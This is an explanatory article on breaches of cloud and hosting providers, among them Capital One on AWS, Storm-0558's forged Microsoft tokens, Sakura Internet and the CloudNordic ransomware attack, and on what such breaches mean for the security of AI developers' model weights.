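# Cyberattacks on cloud and hosting providers, and what they mean for AI developers who rely on them

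## What compute providers hold, and whose failure a breach is

A compute provider is a firm that rents out computing power, storage or hosting to other organisations. The largest general providers, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. Thousands of smaller companies host websites, email and databases for customers who prefer not to run their own servers. Banks and governments depend on compute providers. Most AI developers do too, because few can build their own data centres.

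Cloud and hosting providers keep many organisations' secrets in a few places run by outsiders, and attackers have targeted them. Documented break-ins range from petty theft of computing time to state espionage. For an AI developer, the worst case is the theft of a model that may have taken months and a great deal of money to train, since a thief can copy it in hours. Whether a break-in can lead to such a theft depends mostly on which part of the provider's business the attacker enters, but press reports tend to call all of these break-ins "cloud breaches".

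### How a rented machine works

The lowest layer of a cloud service is a physical server in a data centre, with processors, memory, disks, a network connection and, for AI work, typically about eight accelerator chips (GPUs). A customer seldom gets the whole server. A program called the hypervisor runs on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines, each of which looks from the inside like a separate computer with its own operating system. Two tenants (customers who share the provider's machines) can have virtual machines on the same server without knowing it. The hypervisor is the main part of isolation, the set of barriers that keep tenants out of each other's data, because it decides which part of the memory each virtual machine can access. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine on the server.

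Containers are a lighter way to share a server than virtual machines. A container packages one application with the files it needs, and many containers run on a single operating system and share its kernel (the core program that manages memory and devices). They start in about a second and cost little, but they isolate customers less securely, because one flaw in the shared kernel can expose every container that uses it. Cautious providers therefore put different customers' containers in different virtual machines. Some developers instead rent "bare metal", a whole server without the provider's hypervisor, though the provider still controls the network, the building and the low-level software that starts the machine.

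Customers manage all this remotely, through a web page or a program that sends requests. The control plane, the administration system through which a provider creates, changes and deletes customers' machines, carries out those requests. Depending on the service, it can copy a disk, reset a password or open a machine to the internet. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Sakura Internet's Breach Disclosure Teaches Us*, explains that attackers like the control plane because it already reaches every customer's servers, while breaking into them one at a time is slow. An intruder there also bypasses any security customers have added to their own servers, such as a longer password.

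The control plane recognises its users by credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity. Programs need credentials too, since an application that fetches files from storage has to prove that it is acting for their owner. Developers often keep these secrets in environment variables, which are settings stored with a hosted application. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also offers an instance metadata service, an address that software can reach only from inside the virtual machine and from which it collects temporary credentials. AWS explains in *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* that customers therefore no longer have to write long-lived secrets into their machines by hand. This is a real improvement, but anyone who can make a program on the machine send a request of their choosing may get the credentials back in the reply,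 which matters for the Capital One case below.

AI developers often add one more layer by using an AI hosting platform, a service for running AI models or applications. Many of these platforms own no servers. They rent machines from an upstream provider, often a hyperscaler, and resell them with easier tools. A developer's application may then run in a container that the platform manages, inside a virtual machine that belongs to the platform's account with the hyperscaler. Each layer has its own control plane and credentials. The main concern is the platform's credentials for the upstream account, because a single key can give access to the machines of every developer on the platform.

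### What an AI developer keeps there

The most valuable thing a compute provider holds for an AI developer is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the model, and nobody can cancel that copy as a developer can cancel a lost password within minutes.

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and as they cross a network, but on ordinary machines it does not protect them while the model runs. A neural network mostly multiplies numbers by its weights, and the chip needs the actual values to do this. When the model starts, software therefore decrypts the weights and loads them into GPU memory, where they stay for as long as the model serves users. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes in this readable form. Methods exist for calculating on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow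 for large models. Chip makers offer a partial solution called confidential computing, a set of features meant to keep the machine's owner from reading data while it is being processed. Without it, whoever controls the machine running a model could copy the weights.

Besides the weights, developers store training data, which may include licensed or private material. Customers' prompts can contain source code, medical questions or business plans, and like the weights, they must be readable while the model answers. Keys and passwords in environment variables give access to other services, including accounts with other AI companies that bill by use. An attacker may also want only the computing power, which they can use or sell.

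### Entering through the customer's account

Incidents can be sorted by what the attacker entered. In an *account breach*, the attacker gets into one customer's account, using the customer's credentials or a mistake the customer made, while the provider's systems work as designed. In a *business-system breach*, the attacker gets into the provider's sales, billing or support records. In a *platform breach*, the attacker gets into the systems that run customers' workloads, as happened at the hosting platform Railway in October 2026.

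The best-known account breach happened in 2019 at Capital One, an American bank that had moved its data to AWS. The intruder was Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer according to CyberScoop. Prosecutors showed at her 2022 trial that she wrote a tool to scan AWS accounts for configuration mistakes, then used the mistakes to download data from more than 30 organisations (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*). On some of the accounts, she also started new servers to mine cryptocurrency for herself. Nothing in that description requires inside access, so her old job probably helped her more through the skills she learned than through any access it gave her.

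Against Capital One, Thompson used server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets an internet-facing server to send a request to an internal address that the attacker can't reach directly. She had the server send a request to the metadata service, which returned the temporary credentials of the bank's machine. The bank had given that machine permission to read far more stored data than its job required, so she was able to copy the records of more than 100 million US customers. Capital One learned of the breach from an outsider's emailed tip and then went to the FBI. It paid an $80 million fine and $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits.

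Amazon held that its responsibility stopped at the bank's account. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed, and in October 2019 they asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate. Wyden's office, in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that AWS was vulnerable to this kind of request. According to PubKGroup, a news service on government contracting, the senators said Amazon had known of the danger since 2014. Amazon replied that the forged request was one of many steps Thompson took after she was already inside the bank's systems, and that she could have used another method instead. Both accounts can be true. The bank was responsible for the excessive permission and the hole in its outer defences, but AWS designed the service that connected them, which gave credentials in response to any request from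 the machine.

Snowflake's customers had a similar experience in 2024. Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies on machines it rents from the hyperscalers. Attackers logged in to its customers' accounts, including those of AT&T, Ticketmaster and the bank Santander, with user names and passwords that malware had collected from the computers of employees and contractors, in some cases as far back as 2020. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected, and found no sign that the passwords had come from Snowflake's own systems. The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password was enough to get in. Snowflake offered this protection, but each user had to switch it on. Customers' administrators could not require it for everyone until July 2024, after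 the thefts.

In March 2026, intruders broke into the European Commission's AWS environment. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, traced the intrusion with high confidence to Trivy, a program that checks software for security holes. Attackers had added malicious code to Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal updates. On 19 March the intruders used it to obtain a key to the AWS environment. They searched for further secrets the same day and created a second key under an existing user's name to avoid detection. The Commission's security centre received alerts on 24 March, partly because of an unusual volume of traffic, and the Commission disabled the stolen key and the new ones the next day. By then the intruders had taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. That is roughly two-thirds the size of the 70-billion-weight model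 above, so a model's size alone does not protect it from theft. On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published all the stolen data.

AWS said its services had "operated as designed". Webhosting.today (2026), an industry publication, agreed and said the cause of the breach lay entirely on the customer's side. That judgement predates CERT-EU's findings and seems slightly too simple in light of them, because the attackers got in through a scanning tool made by a third company. But the Commission had let the tool run where it could read a key with management rights over several other AWS accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used those rights to move further. Its advice to other organisations is largely about limiting this exposure by keeping powerful credentials away from the systems that build and test software, and by giving each credential only the permissions it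 needs.

### Entering through the provider's office

Sakura Internet is a Japanese provider that sells inexpensive web hosting as well as cloud servers and AI chips. It has a small role in national AI policy. Its stock exchange filing *特別利益及び特別損失の計上に関するお知らせ* (2025) records 6,365 million yen in state subsidies for its GPU cloud. The government has also selected its general cloud for the shared platform on which Japanese public bodies run their systems.

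On 9 August 2026 Sakura Internet detected an anomaly in its rental-server business, in which many small customers share machines. While investigating, it found signs of an earlier incident. Its *「当社システムへの不正アクセスに関するお知らせ」について* (2026), published on 19 August, disclosed possible unauthorised access to the sales management system, potentially affecting up to 1,360,563 member accounts. The records contain names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, as well as which services each customer rents, for how long and at what price. The company keeps no credit card numbers. It stressed that this system is separate from the ones that run its cloud services.

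The final findings came on 10 September. @IT's *さくらインターネット、3年続いた不正アクセス 初期パスワードも平文保存* (2026) reported that the access to the sales system took place between April 2023 and March 2026, and that Sakura discovered it only while looking for the cause of a different problem. The figure of 1.36 million counts every account whose data an intruder could have viewed. Sakura found no clear evidence that anyone had taken the data, but this offers limited reassurance because the access spanned almost three years and the company concedes gaps in its records elsewhere in the same investigation.

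For a developer who rented Sakura's GPUs, this looks like a leak of contact and billing details, which contain no weights but would help an attacker choose targets by showing who rents what, and on what scale. The sales system also held the initial passwords of some rental servers, and the initial administrator passwords of some virtual servers, without hashing, the one-way scrambling that keeps a stolen password list from being directly usable. Anyone who obtained these passwords could have used them to log in to servers whose customers had never changed them. Sakura changed the passwords of rental-server customers in that position and asked the virtual-server customers to change theirs. A breach of a business system can lead to account breaches in this way, long after the original entry.

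The anomaly of 9 August was a third kind of incident, a platform breach. According to Hamamoto, the attacker reached customers' rental servers through Sakura's own management environment. Sakura first counted 583 affected accounts, then added 368 that it could not rule out, for a total of 951. It found malware on some of the servers, and traces of suspicious activity from July 2025 onward that it could not explain because its records were too limited. It found no clear evidence linking this intrusion to the one in the sales system, and no signs of entry in its other services. The headline figure of 1.36 million comes from the sales system breach, which was the less invasive of the two. The intruder on the rental servers could have accessed mail, website files and anything else stored in the 951 accounts.

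### Shared responsibility and its defaults

The industry divides the blame under a rule it calls shared responsibility. The provider is responsible for the cloud itself, which includes the buildings, the hardware, the hypervisor and the control plane. The customer is responsible for what it does in the cloud, which includes its accounts and permissions, its own software and its data. The exact division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to keep the operating system up to date, while one who rents a ready-made database leaves that to the provider. By this rule, an account breach is the customer's failure, and the provider is responsible for the other two.

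This division of labour is sensible, because a provider cannot know which of a bank's employees should read which files. But the provider also sets the defaults, which apply when a customer does nothing, and most customers leave most settings alone. Carelessness may fully explain one customer's data loss, but when one scanning tool opens the accounts of more than 30 organisations, it is hard to believe that each failed independently, and the product they shared deserves some scrutiny too.

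The AWS metadata service shows how slowly defaults can change. In November 2019, four months after Thompson's arrest, AWS introduced a second version with protections against forged requests of the kind she had used. But it still called the old version "fully secure", promised to keep supporting it, and left customers to make the switch. AWS later announced in *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* that newly released types of machine would use only the new version from mid-2024. Its guidance still warns that machines from before that date may be running the old one. The delay is defensible, since a sudden change would have broken software that customers had built around the earlier version, and providers are rightly wary of causing outages. But for almost five years, the safer arrangement depended on each customer hearing about it and acting. Snowflake's customers were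 in much the same position because its second proof of identity was optional.

The rule is harder to apply when a provider's customer is also a provider. The Commission's AWS account ran a web hosting service, and CERT-EU estimates that the stolen data relates to as many as 71 of that service's clients, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. For AWS, this was an account breach and the customer's responsibility. Those EU bodies, however, had given no key to a poisoned scanner and had no AWS settings to correct. Their provider was the Commission, so for them this was a platform failure. A developer on an AI hosting platform that runs on a hyperscaler is in the same position. If everything the developer stored on the platform were stolen, the hyperscaler could still truthfully report that its own services had worked as designed.

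## Stolen signing keys and staff accounts: state spying through the provider

In 2023, spies linked to China read the email of senior American officials in Microsoft's cloud, through no fault in the customers' settings. The intruders had a signing key, the secret number a provider uses to mark login tokens as genuine, so they could open mailboxes without a password. Groups linked to states have targeted the login systems of large providers since at least 2009, mostly to get correspondence. But those systems also control access to rented servers and the files on them, which for an AI developer include model weights.

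### How a provider signs and checks a token

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity service checks their password and any second proof of identity, then gives their computer a token. The token is a short piece of text containing the user's identity, their organisation, the service it is for and its expiry time. The computer sends the token with every later request, so the user doesn't have to type a password each time they open a message.

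The mail server must be able to tell genuine tokens from forged ones, so the identity service signs each token using a pair of mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. It calculates a signature *s* from the token's text *m* and the private key, and attaches *s* to the token. The mail server then runs a second calculation on *m*, *s* and the public key, which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* from exactly that text. The identity service can publish the public key because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

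As well as verifying the signature, the server must check that the key has authority over this kind of account, that the token is for this service and this customer, and that the token has not expired. Programmers have to write these checks separately and can easily leave one out without noticing, because genuine tokens will still work.

Most systems do all this without contacting the identity service again. That makes them fast, but the mail server has no record of which tokens the identity service issued. Someone who steals the private key can write a token for any user the key covers, and the server will accept it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help, because it happens before the identity service issues a token, and the thief skips that stage. A single stolen token is much less serious, because it usually gives access to one account until it expires. Providers limit the damage from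 a stolen signing key by rotation, which means replacing keys at regular intervals and having servers reject the old ones.

### The 2016 key

Most of what the public knows about the 2023 intrusion comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations for this review, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558. The Board considers them an espionage group affiliated with the Chinese state, active since about 2000.

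Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers and organisations. It designed the consumer system more than 20 years ago, and staff replaced its signing keys by hand, at long intervals. Microsoft later automated key rotation in the organisations' system, now called Entra ID, and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, it stopped rotating consumer keys. It had planned to retire a 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this, and it had no automatic alert to warn staff that such an old key was still active. Like AWS's slow retirement of its old metadata service, the decision to stop rotation reduced the risk of a disruption that customers would notice within minutes, but left a weakness that would cause no trouble until someone exploited it.

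The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single address from which software could fetch the public keys for both its consumer and business systems. It did not adequately update the code libraries that check tokens, so some applications, including email, accepted either kind of key. The mail server confirmed that a Microsoft key had signed the token but did not check whether that key was valid for business accounts. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could enter essentially any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

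The group used this access sparingly. From mid-May 2023, and perhaps earlier, it entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Armed Services Committee. They also included four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It targeted staff preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing that June.

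Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to reduce the risk of detection. The Board thinks the group also prioritised valuable and time-sensitive mail. The attack affected only 22 organisations because the intruders chose few targets. Nothing in Microsoft's systems would have stopped them from reaching more.

The group could have entered more than email. The Board found that other cloud applications also trusted tokens signed with the stolen key, some by design and others because of faulty checks. Wiz, a cloud security company, had concluded in July 2023 that the key could give access to far more than Microsoft first reported. Microsoft concluded from its logs that the group had entered only Exchange Online.

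### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023. It used a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed, which most customers didn't have and Microsoft included only in a premium licence. Drawing on three years' experience of odd mailbox activity, State's security staff had listed the applications that normally opened the department's mail, then written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when activity departed from that pattern. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal, but the staff investigated it and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

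For ten days Microsoft assumed that someone had stolen passwords or tokens in one of the usual ways. Its early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to spend two days needlessly collecting victims' phones and other devices. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the intruders' tokens were signed with a consumer key that should no longer have been signing anything. It revoked the key around then, though the Board's report gives the date as 24 June in one place and 26 June or later in another. Microsoft's own identity service was not using the key, so any token signed with it had to be forged, and the company could search its records for these tokens to identify the victims. The group almost immediately began phishing for access to the same mailboxes, which strongly suggests that its forged tokens had stopped working.

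Other victims could do little to investigate. Many had not paid for the log and so, as Lawfare pointed out, could not have detected the intrusion. The Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the intruders' access to the department's data to 21 June, but later records showed access from 6 June. Microsoft could turn on the fuller logging from then on, but it had never collected the earlier data for customers without the premium licence. Without the log, even a skilled security team had no data to examine. Selling it to everyone would not have solved the whole problem, though, since few organisations that had it studied it closely, and a small company would struggle to do what the State Department did.

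Storm-0558 was running part of its operation from a virtual server at another American hosting company. On 21 June, investigators used legal process to obtain a copy of the server's disk, which later led them to another State Department account that the group had entered.

Microsoft's warnings to individuals had mixed success, as some recipients took them for spam. Congressman Bacon received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked suspicious and changed the password without using the link. He learned what had happened only when the FBI contacted him a month later.

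### How the key got out

By March 2024, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key at its creation to a quantum computer powerful enough to break public-key cryptography. For each one, a team tried to show how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

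Microsoft had nevertheless published an answer in a blog post on 6 September 2023. It said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that Windows can save for engineers to examine, had wrongly included the key. According to the post, staff then moved the dump out of the isolated signing environment to a place where an engineer's compromised account could reach it. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes Microsoft as calling this "the most probable mechanism" and conceding that it had no logs of the theft.

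Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, more than six months after publication and after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, and it was surely right, because customers who read the post would have thought that Microsoft had found and closed the security hole. The hole might still have been open, and the Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Microsoft's amended post kept a version of the theory as its "leading hypothesis", that staff errors had let the key out of the signing environment and the intruders had found it through the engineer's account.

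There is better evidence for the intrusion through the engineer's account. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and advanced networking. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without detecting the compromise, and the engineer connected to Microsoft's network from that device. The intruders captured a login token and used it to pose as the engineer. Between April and August 2021 they looked through internal documents and were particularly interested in how Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, manages its services and users' identities.

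This is what one would expect of a group looking for signing keys, and the dates fit the crash dump theory. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that the two intrusions are connected. It suspects a connection because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 entered its network. That is a fairly weak reason, because whoever took the key left no trace that Microsoft could find.

### Operation Aurora and the controls other providers built

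Providers had reason to expect an attack of this kind. In mid-December 2009 Google detected a break-in, part of a campaign now known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) announced that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google thought the attackers mainly wanted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and had largely failed. They had reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but not the contents of any emails.

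The theft looked more serious in April 2010, when the New York Times, in an article reprinted by Deccan Herald, reported that the intruders had taken the source code of Gaia, which controlled logins to almost all of Google's web services. An employee in China had clicked on a link in an instant message. From that person's computer the intruders reached the machines of developers in California, and from there the store of source code. They copied what they wanted to computers owned by Rackspace, a Texan hosting company, without its knowledge. The account rests on one anonymous source, and Google declined to comment on the details. The intruders do not seem to have taken any user passwords, but IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* explained the worry that they could search the code for weaknesses Google had overlooked.

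Google's threat analysts have since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and to the 2011 theft from RSA, a security company. In the RSA theft, intruders took secret keys used to generate login codes for tens of millions of people. Google told the Board that the Aurora group had tried to find out which engineers wrote companies' login software and where the companies kept the keys for login cookies. If these links are right, some of the people who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 belonged to a circle that had been studying login systems for well over a decade.

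In response, Google rebuilt its own system to rely as far as possible on *stateful tokens*, which it records in a database when it issues them. It later accepts only tokens that appear in the database, so a forged token would fail even with a valid signature. Google also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the period for which it accepts tokens it does not record.

Amazon and Oracle use different designs. At AWS, each user or program has its own secret, and software uses it to derive a key with limited scope that signs each request separately. Someone who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat that action. Oracle requires a separate key pair for each customer, so a thief with one customer's private key can't impersonate the others.

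The Board concluded that other providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and that these could have blocked or detected the forgeries. It called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. However, its account of the rival systems comes from briefings by the companies that built them, which had good reason to describe them favourably. The Board also found that each practice it recommended was used by at least one major provider, which leaves open whether any provider used them all. These designs mainly protect against forgery, and less against the misuse of genuine credentials, such as those Paige Thompson used to take Capital One's data from AWS.

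Duo, a security company, was more forgiving, arguing that most of the problems behind the intrusion are neither unique to Microsoft nor simple to fix. It quoted Katie Moussouris, a Board member who took no part in this review because she used to work on security at Microsoft. She emphasised how hard it is to protect some of the oldest software on the market while developing new products. Her description fits the consumer key system and explains why a complete redesign took so long, but it does much less to excuse the lack of a simple warning that a key was several years old.

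### The Russian intrusion into staff email

While the Board was still at work, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into the company by a simpler route. The US and British governments identify the group as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 it began password spraying (trying a few likely passwords on many accounts) and got into an old test account. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) says the account had no multi-factor authentication. From there the group took control of an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. It used those rights to read the email of senior leaders and of legal and cybersecurity staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

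Microsoft noticed the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. It found the activity in a type of audit log that it had made available to more customers the year before. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced the intrusion and said it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased its use of some attack methods, such as password spraying, as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft said it still had no evidence that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems. It did not mention AI systems in the March update.

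This breach began in business systems and, like the one at Sakura Internet, later put customers' accounts at risk. Some customers had emailed passwords or other secrets to Microsoft, and the group tried to use the ones it found. *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive issued in April by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, confirmed that the stolen messages included correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft. An AI developer who emails a key to a provider's support staff takes the same risk, however well the provider protects its servers.

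### A flaw in Entra ID

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID that could have allowed more damage than Storm-0558's key, though no known attack used it. Entra ID keeps a separate directory of users, devices and administrators for each organisation. As Mollema described in *One Token to rule them all*, Microsoft's services use a type of internal token to act on users' behalf, and an older interface to the directories did not properly check which organisation such a token came from. With a token from his own test directory, he could therefore pose as any user in another organisation's directory, including its most powerful administrators. He tried this only in directories he had permission to use, but concluded that it would have worked against every organisation on Entra ID, except probably those in separate national clouds.

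As in 2023, Microsoft's software accepted a genuine signature without checking what it was valid for. The consequences could have been wider this time, because a directory's administrators can give themselves rights over everything the organisation rents in Azure. An intruder could have gone from an AI developer's directory to its servers and stored weights. The developer could not have prevented this with stricter settings, since the tokens bypassed customers' access rules. Reading the directory would have left no record, and although changes would usually have been logged, the entries would have looked like a real administrator's work to anyone who did not know the telltale signs.

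Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal monitoring. Outsiders cannot check that finding, and customers had no logs that could confirm it. On 4 September Microsoft publicly registered the flaw as CVE-2025-55241, noting that it "requires no customer action". SecurityWeek objected that this bland wording disguised a far greater threat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability* lists a severity score of 10 out of 10, though it also cites a source that gives 9.

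Mollema thought the internal tokens should never have existed. Each lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it sooner. Microsoft had written that July about removing such outdated practices, but he complained that it did not say how many of its services still used them.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, before the Board had reported. In September 2024 the company said that it had moved the signing keys for consumer accounts and Entra ID into hardware security modules and that the keys were rotated automatically. These modules sign tokens without releasing the key, so an intruder can't simply copy it, but one who controlled the signing service might still be able to make it sign false tokens. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that, to reduce that risk, the company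 had moved the consumer signing service to machines with confidential computing and was doing the same for Entra ID.

The table lists the weaknesses the Board identified and Microsoft's latest reported progress on each. Most of the figures date from November 2025.

| Weakness in 2023 | The Board's remedy | Progress reported by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| A key from 2016 still worked | Frequent, automatic rotation | Automatic rotation for consumer and Entra ID keys |
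| Poor protection of the consumer key | Isolated storage for keys | Keys in hardware modules; about 95% of Entra ID signing machines use confidential computing |
| Different programs checked tokens in different ways | The same checking software everywhere | Standard software checks more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft |
| Servers accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | A record of issued tokens | "High coverage for critical tokens", without a figure |
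| One key covered all consumer accounts | Separate keys for separate customers where possible | Narrower keys for "many key types", without a figure |
| No logs to show how the key got out | Logs kept for as long as a key is active, and at least two years more | Two-year storage of security logs; more than 72% of services fully use the standard log format |

The target in the last row is reasonable but can still fall short. If Storm-0558 took the key in the spring of 2021, as the crash dump theory implies, a log kept for exactly two years would no longer have covered the theft when Microsoft discovered the forgeries in late June 2023. The Board's rule would have preserved those logs, because the key was still active. The difference matters less when keys are rotated often, since each key has a short life.

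Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) gives the latest overall figures: three objectives have reached their target, three are nearing completion and twelve have made significant progress. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* put the total number of objectives at 28 in the spring of 2025. If the total is still about the same, about ten objectives have yet to make significant progress by Microsoft's own measure.

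Several of Microsoft's newer measures address the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard used. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication now covers 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations. Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications, and its "cross-boundary credential isolation", which prevents secrets in one environment from opening another, has reached 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. It now has more than 350 automatic detections for suspicious activity, up from about 250 in November 2025.

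Microsoft estimated that this work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months by April 2025, and called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Rob Joyce, who had sat on the Board that criticised Microsoft, credited the company with significant work on its old systems in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the "largest in history" claim because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products, as it did for an earlier security drive in 2002, but still considered the company sincere. The Board had asked Microsoft to consider prioritising security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

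The percentages are hard to interpret because one gap can be enough for an attacker. Midnight Blizzard needed one test account without multi-factor authentication, and Mollema needed one old interface with a missing check. He found it about twenty months after Microsoft launched the initiative, and well after the company had secured the signing keys. At a company of Microsoft's size, even 0.03% of user and device combinations could be a considerable number, and attackers will look for them. Still, each exception Microsoft removes leaves fewer to find, and a signing key would be much harder to steal now than in 2021.

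All these figures come from Microsoft. The Board wanted CISA to check each year which controls the major providers to the US government had in place, and to publish the results, including any provider's refusal to answer. The Board can no longer press for this because the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

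## Attacks on the systems that run everyone's machines

The spies who used Microsoft's signing key read mail but didn't delete it. Intruders who get into a provider's control plane can also destroy everything customers store with that provider. In August 2023, criminals did this to a Danish hosting company, and most of its customers lost all their data.

### What one administrator's login can reach

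Breaking into the servers of 1,000 customers one by one takes 1,000 separate attacks, because the servers have different passwords and run different software. An administrator of the control plane can read the files on all of them without logging in to any. The administrator orders a snapshot, which is a copy of a server's disk at one moment, attaches the copy to a new server and opens it there. The customer's password protects only the original server. Disk encryption often doesn't prevent this, because the provider's storage system usually holds the key and decrypts the disk for any server that has permission to use it. Deleting a disk takes a single request, and a short program can send the same request for every customer.

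Not every administrator has all these powers. A careful provider lets support staff restart a server without letting them copy its disk, and requires a second person's approval before anyone deletes data in bulk. A disk snapshot also does not capture the contents of GPU memory, but this usually does little to protect an AI developer's model weights, because they are stored on disk as well.

Intruders with this much access can steal data, destroy it or demand money for it. Extortionists usually use ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files with a key that only the attackers hold, and then offer to sell the key. A victim with another copy of the files can refuse, so many gangs also try to encrypt the backups, or copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to publish them, which is known as double extortion. An AI developer with a backup of its weights can recover from encryption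 in the time it takes to copy them back. Backups don't help if the attackers have stolen the weights, and each one gives thieves another place to steal them from.

### CloudNordic's two backups

The attack on CloudNordic, which hosted websites, email and virtual machines, began at about four in the morning on Friday 18 August 2023, according to the translation of the company's notice in BornCity's *CloudNordic* (2023). At the time, the company was moving servers from one data centre to another. It believed that some of them had already been infected with malware without anyone noticing. According to Security Boulevard's *Danish Hosting Firms Lose All Customer Data in Ransomware Attack* (2023), these servers had been on separate networks, but during the move staff connected them to the internal network that CloudNordic used to manage all its machines.

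The attackers used that network to reach the central administration and backup systems. They encrypted the disks of every server, then the replication backup (a continuously updated copy) and the secondary backup. All the machines crashed, and the company lost access to everything, including its own website and email. AzeroCloud, a sister company with the same owner, suffered the same attack. ITPro's *‘Worst case scenario’ ransomware attack cripples Danish cloud provider* cites Danish press reports that hundreds of companies were affected, and CloudNordic confirmed that most of its customers had lost all their data.

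TechTarget points out that this account of the route is CloudNordic's own estimate. Sascha Giese of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, told ITPro that the first break-in had probably happened months earlier. That would fit CloudNordic's theory of a dormant infection, but Giese had no special access to the evidence.

CloudNordic said it could not and would not pay the ransom. It also said there had been no data breach, meaning that it had seen no sign of anyone copying large amounts of data. It thought the attackers had used the administration systems to encrypt whole disks without looking at the contents. This is plausible, since ransomware can work that way, and copying hundreds of companies' disks would have produced a lot of traffic. But the lack of any sign of large-scale copying is much weaker evidence against a small theft, because a file of passwords takes up almost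 no space and anyone able to encrypt every disk could probably have read a few of them.

The distinction made little practical difference to customers. CloudNordic set up new, empty web, mail and name servers and told customers how to rebuild their sites or move to another host. Proteus Cyber's *Ransomware Attack on CloudNordic paralyzes company and customers* reports that customers without local backups could try the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive might have had a copy of a shop's front page, but it would not have had the shop's orders or email.

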